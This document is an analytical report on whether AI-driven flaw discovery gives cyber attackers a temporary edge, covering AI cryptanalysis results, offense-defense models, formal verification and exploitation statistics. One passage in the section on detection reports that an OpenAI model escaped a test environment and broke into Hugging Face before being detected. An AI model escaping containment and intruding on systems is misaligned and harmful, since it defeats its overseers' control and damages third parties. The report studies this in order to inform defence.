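In July, Anthropic published two results from Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method. The other improved attacks on a version of AES with some steps removed. AES is the most widely used method for encrypting data. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither result affected any system in use. Outsiders could check the HAWK attack by running it, since it took a few hours against a weaker version of the method. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the AES result was harder to verify. Even a computer-checked proof needs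 an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

Around the start of December, Anthropic published work on the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The company found no practical attack but said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. Valsorda considers the result completely theoretical and thinks it should, if anything, raise confidence, because the labs have evidently been looking for weaknesses and this is the best they have found.

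On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director warned that AI companies had disclosed a different set of discoveries, which affected some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told owners of national security systems to speed up their migration. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the call for a faster move. Britain's NCSC also called for faster work on sensitive and critical systems, but still recommended a measured approach for most users.

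Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave more detail in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that these weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They have also moved the migration of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

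The government had meanwhile asked the laboratories to pause this research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) said it was unclear whether all of them did. According to *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. The joint statement does not mention a pause. In it, the companies endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

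VandeHei describes a fear among officials that China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to break encryption. A pause reduces that risk and gives defenders time, though a few months would do little for those who have to replace equipment. A pause could also delay the discovery of any weakness in the post-quantum standards, which organisations are now installing everywhere.

### Making the next change faster

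The public facts alone show that z can shrink with little notice, for reasons unrelated to quantum computers. An organisation that can replace algorithms quickly, an ability called crypto-agility, is better protected than one that has only installed the best current algorithm. Suppose researchers announce that attackers will be able to forge a common type of signature a year from now. A company that needs six years to replace it will be exposed for five years, while one that needs three months will finish nine months before the attacks become possible.

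Agility shortens y but not x, because changing the algorithm next year does not protect traffic recorded this year. Hybrid key exchange helps protect recorded traffic, because an attacker would have to break both of its methods to read it. NIST has also prepared for the failure of a standard. SLH-DSA does not rely on lattices, and neither does HQC, which NIST chose in March 2025 as a backup for ML-KEM.

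To replace an algorithm, an organisation has to know which of its systems use it. The June order gives CISA until March 2027 to publish guidance on a cryptographic bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the cryptography inside a product. The organisation also has to practise the change on working systems and be able to turn the new algorithm on and the old one off. Much of this work, including the inventory and the staged rollout, resembles installing an ordinary patch, so an organisation that patches slowly will probably change algorithms slowly too.

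The best time to secure this ability in long-lived equipment is before buying it. Hurst suggests asking the vendor to demonstrate how to change the algorithm a device uses to check its updates. If that requires replacing the circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product.

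## Whether a defensive steady state would arrive

Under the hypothesis, defenders will be better off once both sides have adapted to AI than they were before it. Mozilla believes Firefox can reach this steady state. After the company fixed the 271 flaws Claude Mythos Preview had found, the browser's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called its defects "finite" and said defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. He will be right only if defenders remove flaws faster than programmers add new ones and stronger models reveal old ones.

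### How defenders could run out of flaws to fix

A software maker can scan its code before release, so attackers never use the flaws it catches. After release, a single fix can protect every user. Some fixes also protect against many flaws at once, as when Microsoft's firewall blocked attacks on flaws nobody had discovered yet.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, calculated how much such broad fixes help. They studied attacks on AI systems, such as malicious prompts, but the arithmetic applies to any list of flaws. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and each test hits one at random, whether or not somebody has already fixed it. Finding them all takes about 7,500 tests on average, because the last flaw alone takes 1,000. If the flaws belong to 20 equal families, and fixing one flaw fixes its whole family, the average falls to about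 72 tests.

This result assumes that every fix works, that no later update undoes it, and that the list of flaws does not change. Majumdar and Chavan show that if new attacks keep becoming possible, defenders can eventually deal with each one and still never reach a day when they have dealt with them all.

Defenders may not need perfect software, however, because some attackers will give up if attacks stop paying. In the second half of the paper, a defender decides how much to spend on finding flaws and on ending break-ins, and an attacker then decides how hard to search. (Economists call a game in which one side commits first a Stackelberg game.) The attacker gives up completely if

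m × μ ≥ v × r / c,

where m is the rate at which the defender finds flaws, μ is the rate at which it ends break-ins, v is the value of access to the attacker per unit of time, r is the attacker's rate of discovery per unit of effort, and c is the cost of that effort.

In the paper's baseline case, the left side is 1 and the right side is 4, and the attacker exploits half the flaws before the defender finds them. If AI doubles m and r but not μ, the attacker still exploits half. If AI doubles all three, the share falls to 29%, but it returns to 50% if AI also halves the attacker's costs. Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers for illustration and did not use data on real attacks. A spy agency that values access highly would be much harder to deter than a criminal.

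### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more in finding flaws. In their model, a system has N flaws. Attackers put in enough effort to find A of them, and defenders enough to find D. The expected number of zero-days the attackers end up with is

S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

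The first term is the number of flaws the attackers find. The fraction is the chance that the defenders have missed any given one of them. The table applies the formula to a system with 100 flaws when both sides put in equal effort. Its last column adds a complication not in the original model.

| Flaws each side finds | Attackers' zero-days | The same, if defenders fix only 80% of what they find |
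|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 | 20 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 |
| 75 | 19 | 30 |
| 90 | 9 | 25 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 |

At low effort, the two sides mostly find different flaws. When each finds ten, the defenders' fixes remove only one of the attackers' ten, so extra investment on both sides helps the attackers. Once the defenders have found more than half of the flaws, further investment on both sides leaves the attackers with fewer to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. It is the clearest theoretical reason to think that a dangerous transition could lead to a safer steady state.

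The model has three simplifying assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, nobody adds new flaws, and discoveries grow in proportion to effort until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the pattern holds if the discoveries overlap or if each extra unit of effort yields fewer flaws. Overlap helps defenders. If both sides found the same 50 flaws, the attackers would have no zero-days instead of 25. For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-term effect of automated searching could favor either side. AI tools may well produce such overlap, since Aisle and Anthropic independently found the same flaw in OpenSSL.

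The model also assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. If they fix only 80% of them, as in the last column, attackers still have 20 zero-days when both sides have found everything. That is more than twice as many as when both sides had found only ten flaws. To get below that earlier number, defenders would have to fix more than 91 of the 100 flaws. Better search tools alone could therefore take defenders through the dangerous half of the curve and leave them facing more zero-days than at the start.

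Some defenders may never get far along the curve. Murphy and Stone point out that the argument depends on defenders seeing the risk and being able to invest early enough, and that many companies with old software and few security staff don't meet those conditions. If D stays at zero, attackers can use every flaw they find.

### Proving that software is correct

A mathematical proof could end the search for some kinds of flaws. Programmers write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and then prove that the program always does it. Software called a proof checker confirms each step. If the proof and the specification are right, there are no violations for any future model to find, however capable it is.

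*PROMISE* (2026) notes that researchers have proved complex system software correct from end to end, but that writing the proofs takes a lot of work. AI suits this work because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that nobody has to trust the model that suggests a proof, because the checker rejects wrong ones.

In June, a presentation from Lean (2026), the project behind a popular proof-checking language, described a general-purpose AI that translated the compression library zlib from C into Lean. The AI then proved that compressing data and decompressing it again returns the original. That theorem covers files the library has compressed itself, so on its own it does not rule out problems when an attacker supplies a malformed file.

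*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes running a fuzzer on a verified version of zlib. In 105 million runs, the fuzzer triggered no memory errors in the application's own code, an unusually good result for this kind of software. But it exposed two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One could make the program unavailable, which no specification ruled out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on.

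The checker can be wrong too. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug that made Lean accept a bogus short proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Other programmers have written independent checkers for Lean, so a cautious company can run an important proof through several.

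A bad specification is harder to catch. Suppose one for a password-reset page requires a valid code but doesn't require codes to expire. A program can satisfy it and still let in an attacker who finds a code from last year. *SWE-Proof* (2026), by researchers at three US universities and Amazon's cloud division, suggests that such gaps are common. It applied formal verification to 500 real software problems that Claude Opus 4.8 had to fix. A quarter of the patches that passed ordinary tests were wrong for some inputs. With a correct formal specification, the model solved 95% of the problems instead of 85%. But specifications often covered only part of the required behaviour. They were incomplete in 92% of the unsolved cases and 51% of the solved ones.

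Proofs are therefore most promising for components whose job is easy to define, such as compressing files or checking signatures. They help much less with a hospital's booking system, because staff may disagree about what it should do.

### New code, stronger models and rising costs

Garfinkel and Dafoe's least realistic assumption is that the supply of flaws is fixed. Murphy and Stone note that real systems change as companies add features, suppliers alter the underlying code, and new employees join. Even a bug fix can create a flaw. They also cite the researcher Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to lead to "a larger number of more complex products to defend".

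Suppose a company's programmers introduce 100 flaws a month and a scanner catches 90 of them before release. If AI helps the programmers write three times as much code at the same error rate, 30 flaws a month get through instead of 10. To get back to 10, the scanner would have to catch almost 97% of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect better tools to favour defenders decisively only if flaws are discovered faster than new ones are introduced.

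Stronger models can also reveal flaws in code that a weaker model has already searched. Firefox got 22 security fixes from the search with Claude Opus 4.6 and 271 from the later one with Mythos Preview, according to Mozilla's account in Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). The second search may also have covered more code, which could explain part of the difference. Still, Firefox was far from free of flaws after the first search. Mozilla has found no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, which makes Holley's optimism more plausible, but a future model may find flaws that no person would.

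Searching code thoroughly for flaws may also become too expensive for defenders. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report from the US think tank Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) points out that traditional security tools cost little to run, while the best AI models do better the longer they run. If a thorough search cost $1 per line of code, a company with 10 million lines would have to pay $10 million to search everything, while an attacker could search 100,000 promising lines for $100,000. Withers adds that complex software has a practically inexhaustible supply of flaws, so spending more would keep uncovering them.

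There are two good replies. Withers's own figures show the price of a given capability falling at least tenfold a year, so a search that only rich attackers can afford today will soon be cheap for defenders. Defenders can also share the cost, since one search of a popular program protects all its users. The argument is therefore strongest for custom software that only one organisation uses. Withers thought AI tools helped defenders slightly more overall, and gave more space to the opposite possibility because of how serious it would be, not because the evidence for it was stronger.

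Attackers can also deceive people instead of searching code. Withers reported in 2025 that experts generally thought AI had helped attackers most with deception. Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing for later work, but their analysis of missile defence suggests what to expect. A ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of missiles, so if both sides fire twice as many, twice as many get through. Likewise, if an email filter stops 99% of phishing messages and one in ten of the rest succeeds, 1,000 messages produce one victim and 10,000 produce ten. More investment by both sides never starts to favour the defenders. Phishing-resistant sign-in can change this because the victim has no password to give away, but few workers use it so far.

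### Blank's arms race and the detection argument

The entrepreneur Steve Blank, in *Anthropic Mythos*, doubts that defenders can stabilise their systems by responding once. After Edward Snowden leaked US intelligence secrets in 2013, institutions had about a decade to absorb a single shock, but Blank expects AI-driven attack capability to double every four months. A response fast enough today would then be eight times too slow in a year and 64 times too slow in two. Under such growth, he writes, "there's no stable equilibrium to return to". He also expects small utilities, hospitals and school districts to remain unpatched for years.

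Blank's claim is narrower than that quotation suggests, because it concerns only defenders who use traditional tools and invest once. He hopes that AI-driven defences will eventually create a new equilibrium.

In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, Lennart Maschmeyer of Georgia Tech expects attackers to have an advantage while defenders are slow to adopt AI, followed by a lasting defensive advantage. An attacker who has broken in usually has to stay hidden until the job is done, which takes deception and creativity that Maschmeyer thinks AI models lack. Defenders need to spot unusual patterns in huge amounts of data, which AI does well. When an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, it took 17,600 actions in four days, and the company's own AI agents helped to detect it quickly. Defenders can also set traps for an AI intruder, such as useless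 tasks that waste the intruder's computing budget.

This answers part of Blank's argument, because a defender can detect an intruder without finding the flaw that let the intruder in. If a company can remove intruders within ten minutes, it can tolerate more unfixed flaws. But Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than most victims, and the model had no obvious reason to avoid detection. The success of AI-written phishing also shows that models can deceive people, though writing a convincing email is easier than hiding in a closely monitored network.

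Maschmeyer doesn't expect detection to solve the problem completely. Determined attackers will still get in, and some may put all their resources into one massive attack before defenders can learn their methods.

### How large a gap continual progress leaves

Suppose AI capability grows at a steady rate g. Defenders need a time L to act on each advance, which includes finding the flaws it reveals and fixing them everywhere. Attackers get the same advance after the defenders' head start, h. At time t, attackers have a capability of g × (t − h), while defenders have protected themselves against a capability of g × (t − L). The difference is

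g × (t − h) − g × (t − L) = g × (L − h),

which does not depend on t. If L is no longer than h, defenders are ready before attackers get the capability, and there is no gap.

The best score on Epoch AI's general capabilities index, for example, has been rising by about 14 points a year. If defenders need 12 months and have a six-month head start, the remaining six months amount to a gap of 7 points (14 × 6/12). This only illustrates the formula, because the index measures general capability, not hacking ability.

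| Case | Gap in index points |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 7 |
| Defenders need 9 months | 3.5 |
| Defenders need 6 months | 0 |
| Head start shrinks to 3 months | 10.5 |
| Progress doubles to 28 points a year | 14 |
| Progress doubles and defenders need 9 months | 7 |

The gap closes if defenders can patch within the head start, or if AI progress stops. Browsers that update themselves may already be fast enough. The gap can also remain but become harmless if models 7 points stronger find almost no new vulnerabilities. Holley in effect predicts this for Firefox, and machine-checked proofs could achieve it for small components.

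If all three quantities stay the same and L is longer than h, the gap stays constant and the transitional window would stay open. Defenders may then have fixed every flaw last year's models could find and still be exposed to the ones this year's models can find.

The gap widens if progress speeds up, the head start shrinks or defenders slow down, for instance because their backlog is growing. It also widens for any device that never receives updates, because its defences stay at the level of the year it was made. Such a device falls another 14 points behind each year until somebody replaces it.

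Exponential growth matters less here than Blank's figures suggest. If capability doubles every four months and attackers stay effectively six months ahead, they will always be 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as capable as the attackers that defenders have prepared for. That ratio would grow eightfold each year only if defenders stopped adapting. However, the absolute difference still doubles every four months, and nobody knows whether the number of successful attacks follows the ratio or the difference.

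### Is delay the attackers' only advantage?

In the formula, attackers are ahead only because defenders act late. But attackers might also get better results from the same model, in which case faster patching would not be enough. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that removed most of the delay. In each of 23 matches on the training platform Hack The Box, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one AI agent attacking the other team's machine and one defending its own, all using Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agents could change their machines immediately, without approval.

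| Result | Teams that achieved it, out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 13 (28%) |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 (54%) |
| Patched a flaw and kept services fully available | 11 (24%) |
| Also kept all intruders out | 7 (15%) |

Defenders patched a flaw significantly more often than attackers broke in. On the two stricter measures of defence, the defenders' and attackers' success rates did not differ by a statistically significant amount. This near parity suggests that much of the attackers' real-world advantage comes from delay rather than greater skill with the same model.

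The evidence for that is weak, however. With so few matches, the 95% confidence interval for the strictest comparison runs from a 4-point advantage for defenders to a 30-point advantage for attackers. The matches lasted only 15 minutes, which cut short attacks that needed several steps. Defenders started with full control of their machines, while attackers had only an address. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. The model is also much weaker than those of late 2026. Two of the seven researchers work for Alias Robotics, which developed the agent software, and the paper recommends that software to defenders.

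Of the 25 teams that patched a flaw, 14 failed to keep their services fully available, in some cases because an agent had changed settings unrelated to the flaw. A bank that tests its patches would catch many such errors, but testing takes time. Part of L is therefore time spent making sure patches work, and AI can safely shorten that part only by making fewer mistakes. Attackers can tolerate mistakes more easily, as Withers notes, because a failed attempt does them little harm.

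Balassone and colleagues suggest that future contests include realistic obstacles, such as requiring patches to go through several stages. Running the same matches with and without a five-minute wait before each patch would show how much the delay alone helps the attackers.

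## Measurements that would show the window opening or closing

Both sides of the argument about the transitional window can cite statistics in their favor. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, estimated in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that in 2025 attackers exploited flaws an average of seven days before their patches were released. VulnCheck found in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) that the share of exploited flaws already under attack by the day of publication had fallen. Both findings can be right because the companies count different flaws and measure from different starting dates.

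### What a useful indicator has to do

A useful indicator has to separate an increase in attacks from an improvement in detection. Suppose attackers exploit 400 flaws a year and researchers notice half of them. If new sensors let researchers notice three-quarters, the count rises from 200 to 300 even though attackers are exploiting no more flaws than before. Better detection may also have lengthened VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws. CrowdSec's *Exploitation in 2026* (2026) describes a network of about 500,000 servers that report attacks. VulnCheck added this network as a source in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 CrowdSec was the first to report 64 of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck newly listed as exploited. Researchers could avoid this problem by counting only attacks on machines they were already watching a year earlier.

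The indicator also has to arrive early enough for defenders to act on it. Tests of AI models can give months of warning, but they measure only what attackers could do, so defenders need records of actual damage as well, even though those often come too late to prevent the next attack.

A change in counting rules should not move the indicator much either. The number of exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data rose sharply from 2024. Garrity links the rise to security companies that had begun assigning CVE numbers to many flaws in plugins for WordPress, a popular program for running websites. Attackers may have exploited such flaws for years before anyone numbered them. Counting only the same products every year would make the indicator less sensitive to such changes.

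### Exploitation in the first half of 2026

The table groups flaws by the time between CVE publication and the earliest evidence of exploitation. The counts come from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

| Earliest evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days later | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days later | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
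| More than a year later | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

The share exploited by publication day fell from 28.93% in 2025 to 23.43%. According to RootShell's *Zero-Day Exploit Surge* (2026), VulnCheck's figure for 2024 was 23.6%, so 2025 may have been an unusual year.

The median time from publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, largely because flaws more than a year old made up less of the list. The share of flaws exploited within 31 days hardly changed, at 38.0% in 2025 and 38.6% in 2026. If attackers lose interest in old flaws, the median falls even if they exploit new ones no faster than before.

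Garrity also grouped flaws by publication date. Attackers exploited about 200 of those published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days, close to the half-year figures of 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024.

One row of the table suggests a change. In half a year, attackers first exploited 75 flaws between one and 31 days after publication, compared with 80 in all of 2025. Attacks that use AI to turn patches into exploits would show up in this row, but faster publication could also explain the increase. A flaw that attackers first use on a Wednesday moves from the first row to the second if its CVE entry is published that Monday instead of that Friday. Half a year of data is too little to tell these explanations apart.

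VulnCheck's list grew by 10% compared with the previous six months, while the number of published CVEs grew by 45%. New exploited flaws therefore fell to 1.4% of new CVEs, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. This ratio is a poor measure of safety because it falls whenever researchers publish more flaws that nobody wants to exploit, even if attackers exploit as many flaws as before.

Garrity also checked 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as for flaws in general. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 2.2%. The result suggests that flaws found with AI are not unusually likely to be exploited once researchers disclose them. We can infer little from it about flaws that attackers find with AI, because attackers don't record their use of AI in a public database.

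Garrity concluded that the available evidence did not justify the alarm about AI-assisted discovery, but his data end in June 2026, when the leading open-weight models were still months behind Claude Mythos Preview. Few attackers would have had a model that capable, so exploitation should have been flat whether or not a window was about to open. The first half of 2026 is therefore more useful as a baseline for later comparisons than as a test of whether AI will give attackers a temporary advantage.

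### How similar attacks produce conflicting headlines

Mandiant's average time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 in 2021–22 and five in 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. It reached minus seven in 2025, before the 2026 models existed.

A negative average does not mean that attackers exploit most patched flaws immediately. Mandiant measures from the release of the patch, so zero-days count as negative times. In 2023 they made up 97 of the 138 flaws it analysed, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Suppose attackers first exploit seven flaws 22 days before the patch and three flaws 28 days after it. The mean is

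(7 × −22 + 3 × 28) / 10 = −7 days,

although every owner had four weeks to install the patches for the last three.

Better detection can also lower the mean, even if attackers have not become any faster. If investigators discover that attackers had been using one of the seven zero-days for a year before its patch, the mean falls from −7 to about −41 days, while the median stays at −22.

The number of known zero-days has been steadier. The Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 a year that it had seen over five years. The group counts only zero-days that somebody has detected and disclosed.

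The security company Rapid7 published three descriptions of the same quarter that seem to contradict one another. Its *Quarterly Threat Landscape Report* (2026) states that newly exploited flaws rose 8% to 40 in the second quarter, and elsewhere that they fell 21% from 45 a year earlier, though a fall from 45 to 40 is 11%. The rise and the fall are compatible if the 8% is measured from the previous quarter, when there would have been 37. A Rapid7 press release (2026) reports a jump "from 8% to 40%", which has no basis in the report. Rapid7's *New Report* (2026), a blog post, gives the best description, calling the number roughly steady. Over the same year, disclosures of high- and critical-severity flaws doubled from 4,268 to 8,539.

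Rapid7's count is also narrow. It included 40 flaws in that quarter, while SecPod's *What Attackers Actually Exploited* found that CISA added 75 to its list. Rapid7 probably counted fewer because it concentrates on newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity.

This selection makes exploitation look fast. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Rapid7 counted 43 newly exploited flaws in the third quarter, with an average of three days from disclosure to exploitation. A flaw disclosed in August but first exploited the following spring cannot appear in a report published in October.

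Suppose ten flaws are published on the same day, and attackers first exploit them 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 40, 90, 200, 400 and 900 days later. A report written after 60 days would include six of them, with a mean delay of 10 days and a median of 4. A report written after three years would include all ten, with a mean of 165 days and a median of 25. Recent flaws will therefore seem to be attacked faster than older ones unless researchers count only attacks within the same number of days after publication.

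The mean and the median can also fall at different rates, because a few flaws with very long delays can account for most of the change in a mean. In Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, the mean time before CISA listed a flaw fell from 61 to 28.5 days between 2024 and 2025, while the median fell from 8.5 to 5.

The choice of list matters too. VulnCheck (2026) listed one flaw in the data tool Metabase and another in Adobe's ColdFusion five days before CISA did, a gap equal to Rapid7's median for 2025.

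The most alarming trend is in CrowdSec's data, where the share of tracked new flaws that attackers exploited within 90 days rose from 8% in late 2024 to 67% in the second quarter of 2026. But CrowdSec's network grew substantially during that period, and the share depends on which flaws it chooses to track. Attackers hit 36% of the exploited flaws within a day of publication, but CrowdSec sees attacks only on internet-facing servers, where attackers can act quickly.

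### The rise since August

CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities shows the clearest sign of a change. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 172 additions from January to July, 13% more than in the same months of 2025. CISA added another 152 from August to 27 November, compared with 72 in the same period a year earlier.

Totals for the year so far partly hid this rise because they included the quiet early months. Rosendahl (2026), in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, a newsletter from Cisco's research group Talos, reported that CISA's additions were up 37% by the end of September while CVEs were up 105%, and concluded that exploitation had not exploded, at least not yet.

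The rise is too large to be chance, but attackers may not be the only cause. Since June, CISA's listing of a flaw has helped determine whether agencies must patch it within three days, and CISA may have changed how readily it lists flaws. If additions to VulnCheck's list also doubled after August, a change in CISA's practice would be a poor explanation for the rise.

Attackers also had many more published flaws to choose from. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number of CVEs for the year passed 70,000 by the end of September and 100,000 by 18 November. The rate rose from about 260 a day through September to roughly 600 a day over the next seven weeks. CISA's additions rose more slowly, from about 0.9 a day to 1.3.

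The new attacks did not come much sooner after publication. Of the flaws from 2026 on CISA's list at the end of September, CISA had added 29% on the day they were published, two percentage points more than in 2025. So far, attackers seem to be exploiting more flaws, with little sign of a shift towards zero-days.

A count of flaws can still miss a large change in harm. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small group of flaws. CrowdSec saw attacks from 444,948 internet addresses on a single flaw, React2Shell, but it is one entry on a list, just like a flaw in a plugin that 50 websites use.

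Ransomware figures are mixed. CISA has marked 28 of this year's additions as used in ransomware attacks, compared with 29 in the same period of 2025. This year's count may grow because CISA often learns of such use later. Rapid7 counted 1,112 US victims on gangs' leak sites in the third quarter, up 26% from 881 in the second. Gangs use these sites to pressure victims, so the number can rise because more victims refuse to pay.

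Insurance claims would be a better measure of harm, because an insurer investigates before paying. The most useful figure would be the number of claims, per 1,000 similar policies, in which the attacker got in through a software flaw. Total payments could rise just because more companies bought insurance. Even good claims data would arrive months after the attacks and leave out the small utilities and businesses that have no insurance.

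Counting attacks that involve AI is harder still, because investigators often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote an attack script. AI played an operational part in 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter, but the true share could be much higher.

### An indicator for each stage

The table gives one indicator for each stage, and one for exploitation itself. Each can be wrong, but their errors have different causes.

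| Stage | Indicator | Opening / closing | Latest value | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker capability | Open-weight models' lag in hacking ability | Shorter / longer | 6–7 months (October 2026) | Measures what attackers could do |
| Discovery | New CVEs | Rising faster than fixes / falling despite equal searching | Over 100,000 in 2026 by 18 November | Includes harmless flaws |
| Fixing | Share of Anthropic's reports known to be patched | Falling / rising | 12% (November 2026) | Misses unannounced fixes |
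| Installation | Exploited flaws still open 91 days after listing | Rising / falling | 20.6% (2025) | Predates the 2026 models |
| Replacement | Industrial devices with known flaws that can no longer be patched | Rising / falling | 46% (2023) | Old data from one company's customers |
| Exploitation | Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication | Rising / falling | About 200 (first half of 2026) | New sensors raise the count |
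| Harm | US victims on ransomware leak sites | Rising / falling | 1,112 (third quarter of 2026) | Gangs choose whom to name |

Each value is comparable only with earlier values from the same source. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch exploited flaws, about twice Verizon's 43. The difference does not show that patching slowed down, because Moody's and Verizon studied different organisations.

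Some popular statistics can look worse when security improves. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 86% to 97% of the serious flaws still open at 1,293 firms were more than 90 days old. If a company with 90 old flaws and 10 new ones starts fixing new flaws twice as fast, it will have 90 old and five new, and the share of old flaws will rise from 90% to about 95%.

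### Readings that would count as evidence

The tests proposed below combine indicators because no single one can show that the window is opening. More discoveries could mean that defenders are clearing out old flaws, and more attacks could mean that a few gangs have grown. The exploitation row assumes that researchers use the same sensors and counting rules throughout.

| Reading | Window opening | Window closing | No window |
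|---|---|---|---|
| Models available to attackers | Match Mythos Preview | Still improving | Have matched Mythos Preview for at least a year |
| Backlog of unfixed flaws | Growing | Shrinking | Growing or shrinking |
| Flaws exploited within 31 days, per half-year | Above 300 twice in a row | Falling for a year after a peak | Still near 200 |
| Harm | Rising faster than before | Falling | On its earlier trend |

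The threshold of 300 allows for ordinary variation. If attackers exploited flaws independently at an average of 200 per half-year, the count would fall between about 170 and 230 roughly 95% of the time. Real counts vary more because attacks often come in clusters, such as campaigns against WordPress plugins.

The table includes the backlog row because a quiet period can be mistaken for safety. If police broke up two large gangs, exploitation and harm might fall for a year while the backlog kept growing. The window would not count as closing, since other attackers could still exploit the unfixed flaws. The table includes the row on models because flat exploitation is evidence against a window only after attackers have had strong models long enough to put them to use.

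If the window opens, slow deployment may not be the cause. To test whether it is, researchers could compare software that updates itself with software that owners patch by hand. If delay is the attackers' main advantage, exploitation of known flaws should rise much more in the hand-patched software. If it rises equally in both, attackers are probably gaining in some other way, such as finding more zero-days.

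As of early December 2026, the measurements suggest on balance that the window is opening, but they do not yet meet the test. Open-weight models have probably matched Mythos Preview for only a month or two. The number of reported flaws without a known patch has tripled since May, and CISA's list has grown twice as fast since August as it did a year earlier. However, the number of flaws linked to ransomware has held steady, which is evidence against an opening window.

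VulnCheck's figures for the second half of the year should settle whether the rise in CISA's list is real. Researchers should compare them with the first-half figures as they stood in July, because evidence that arrives later will keep raising the first-half count.
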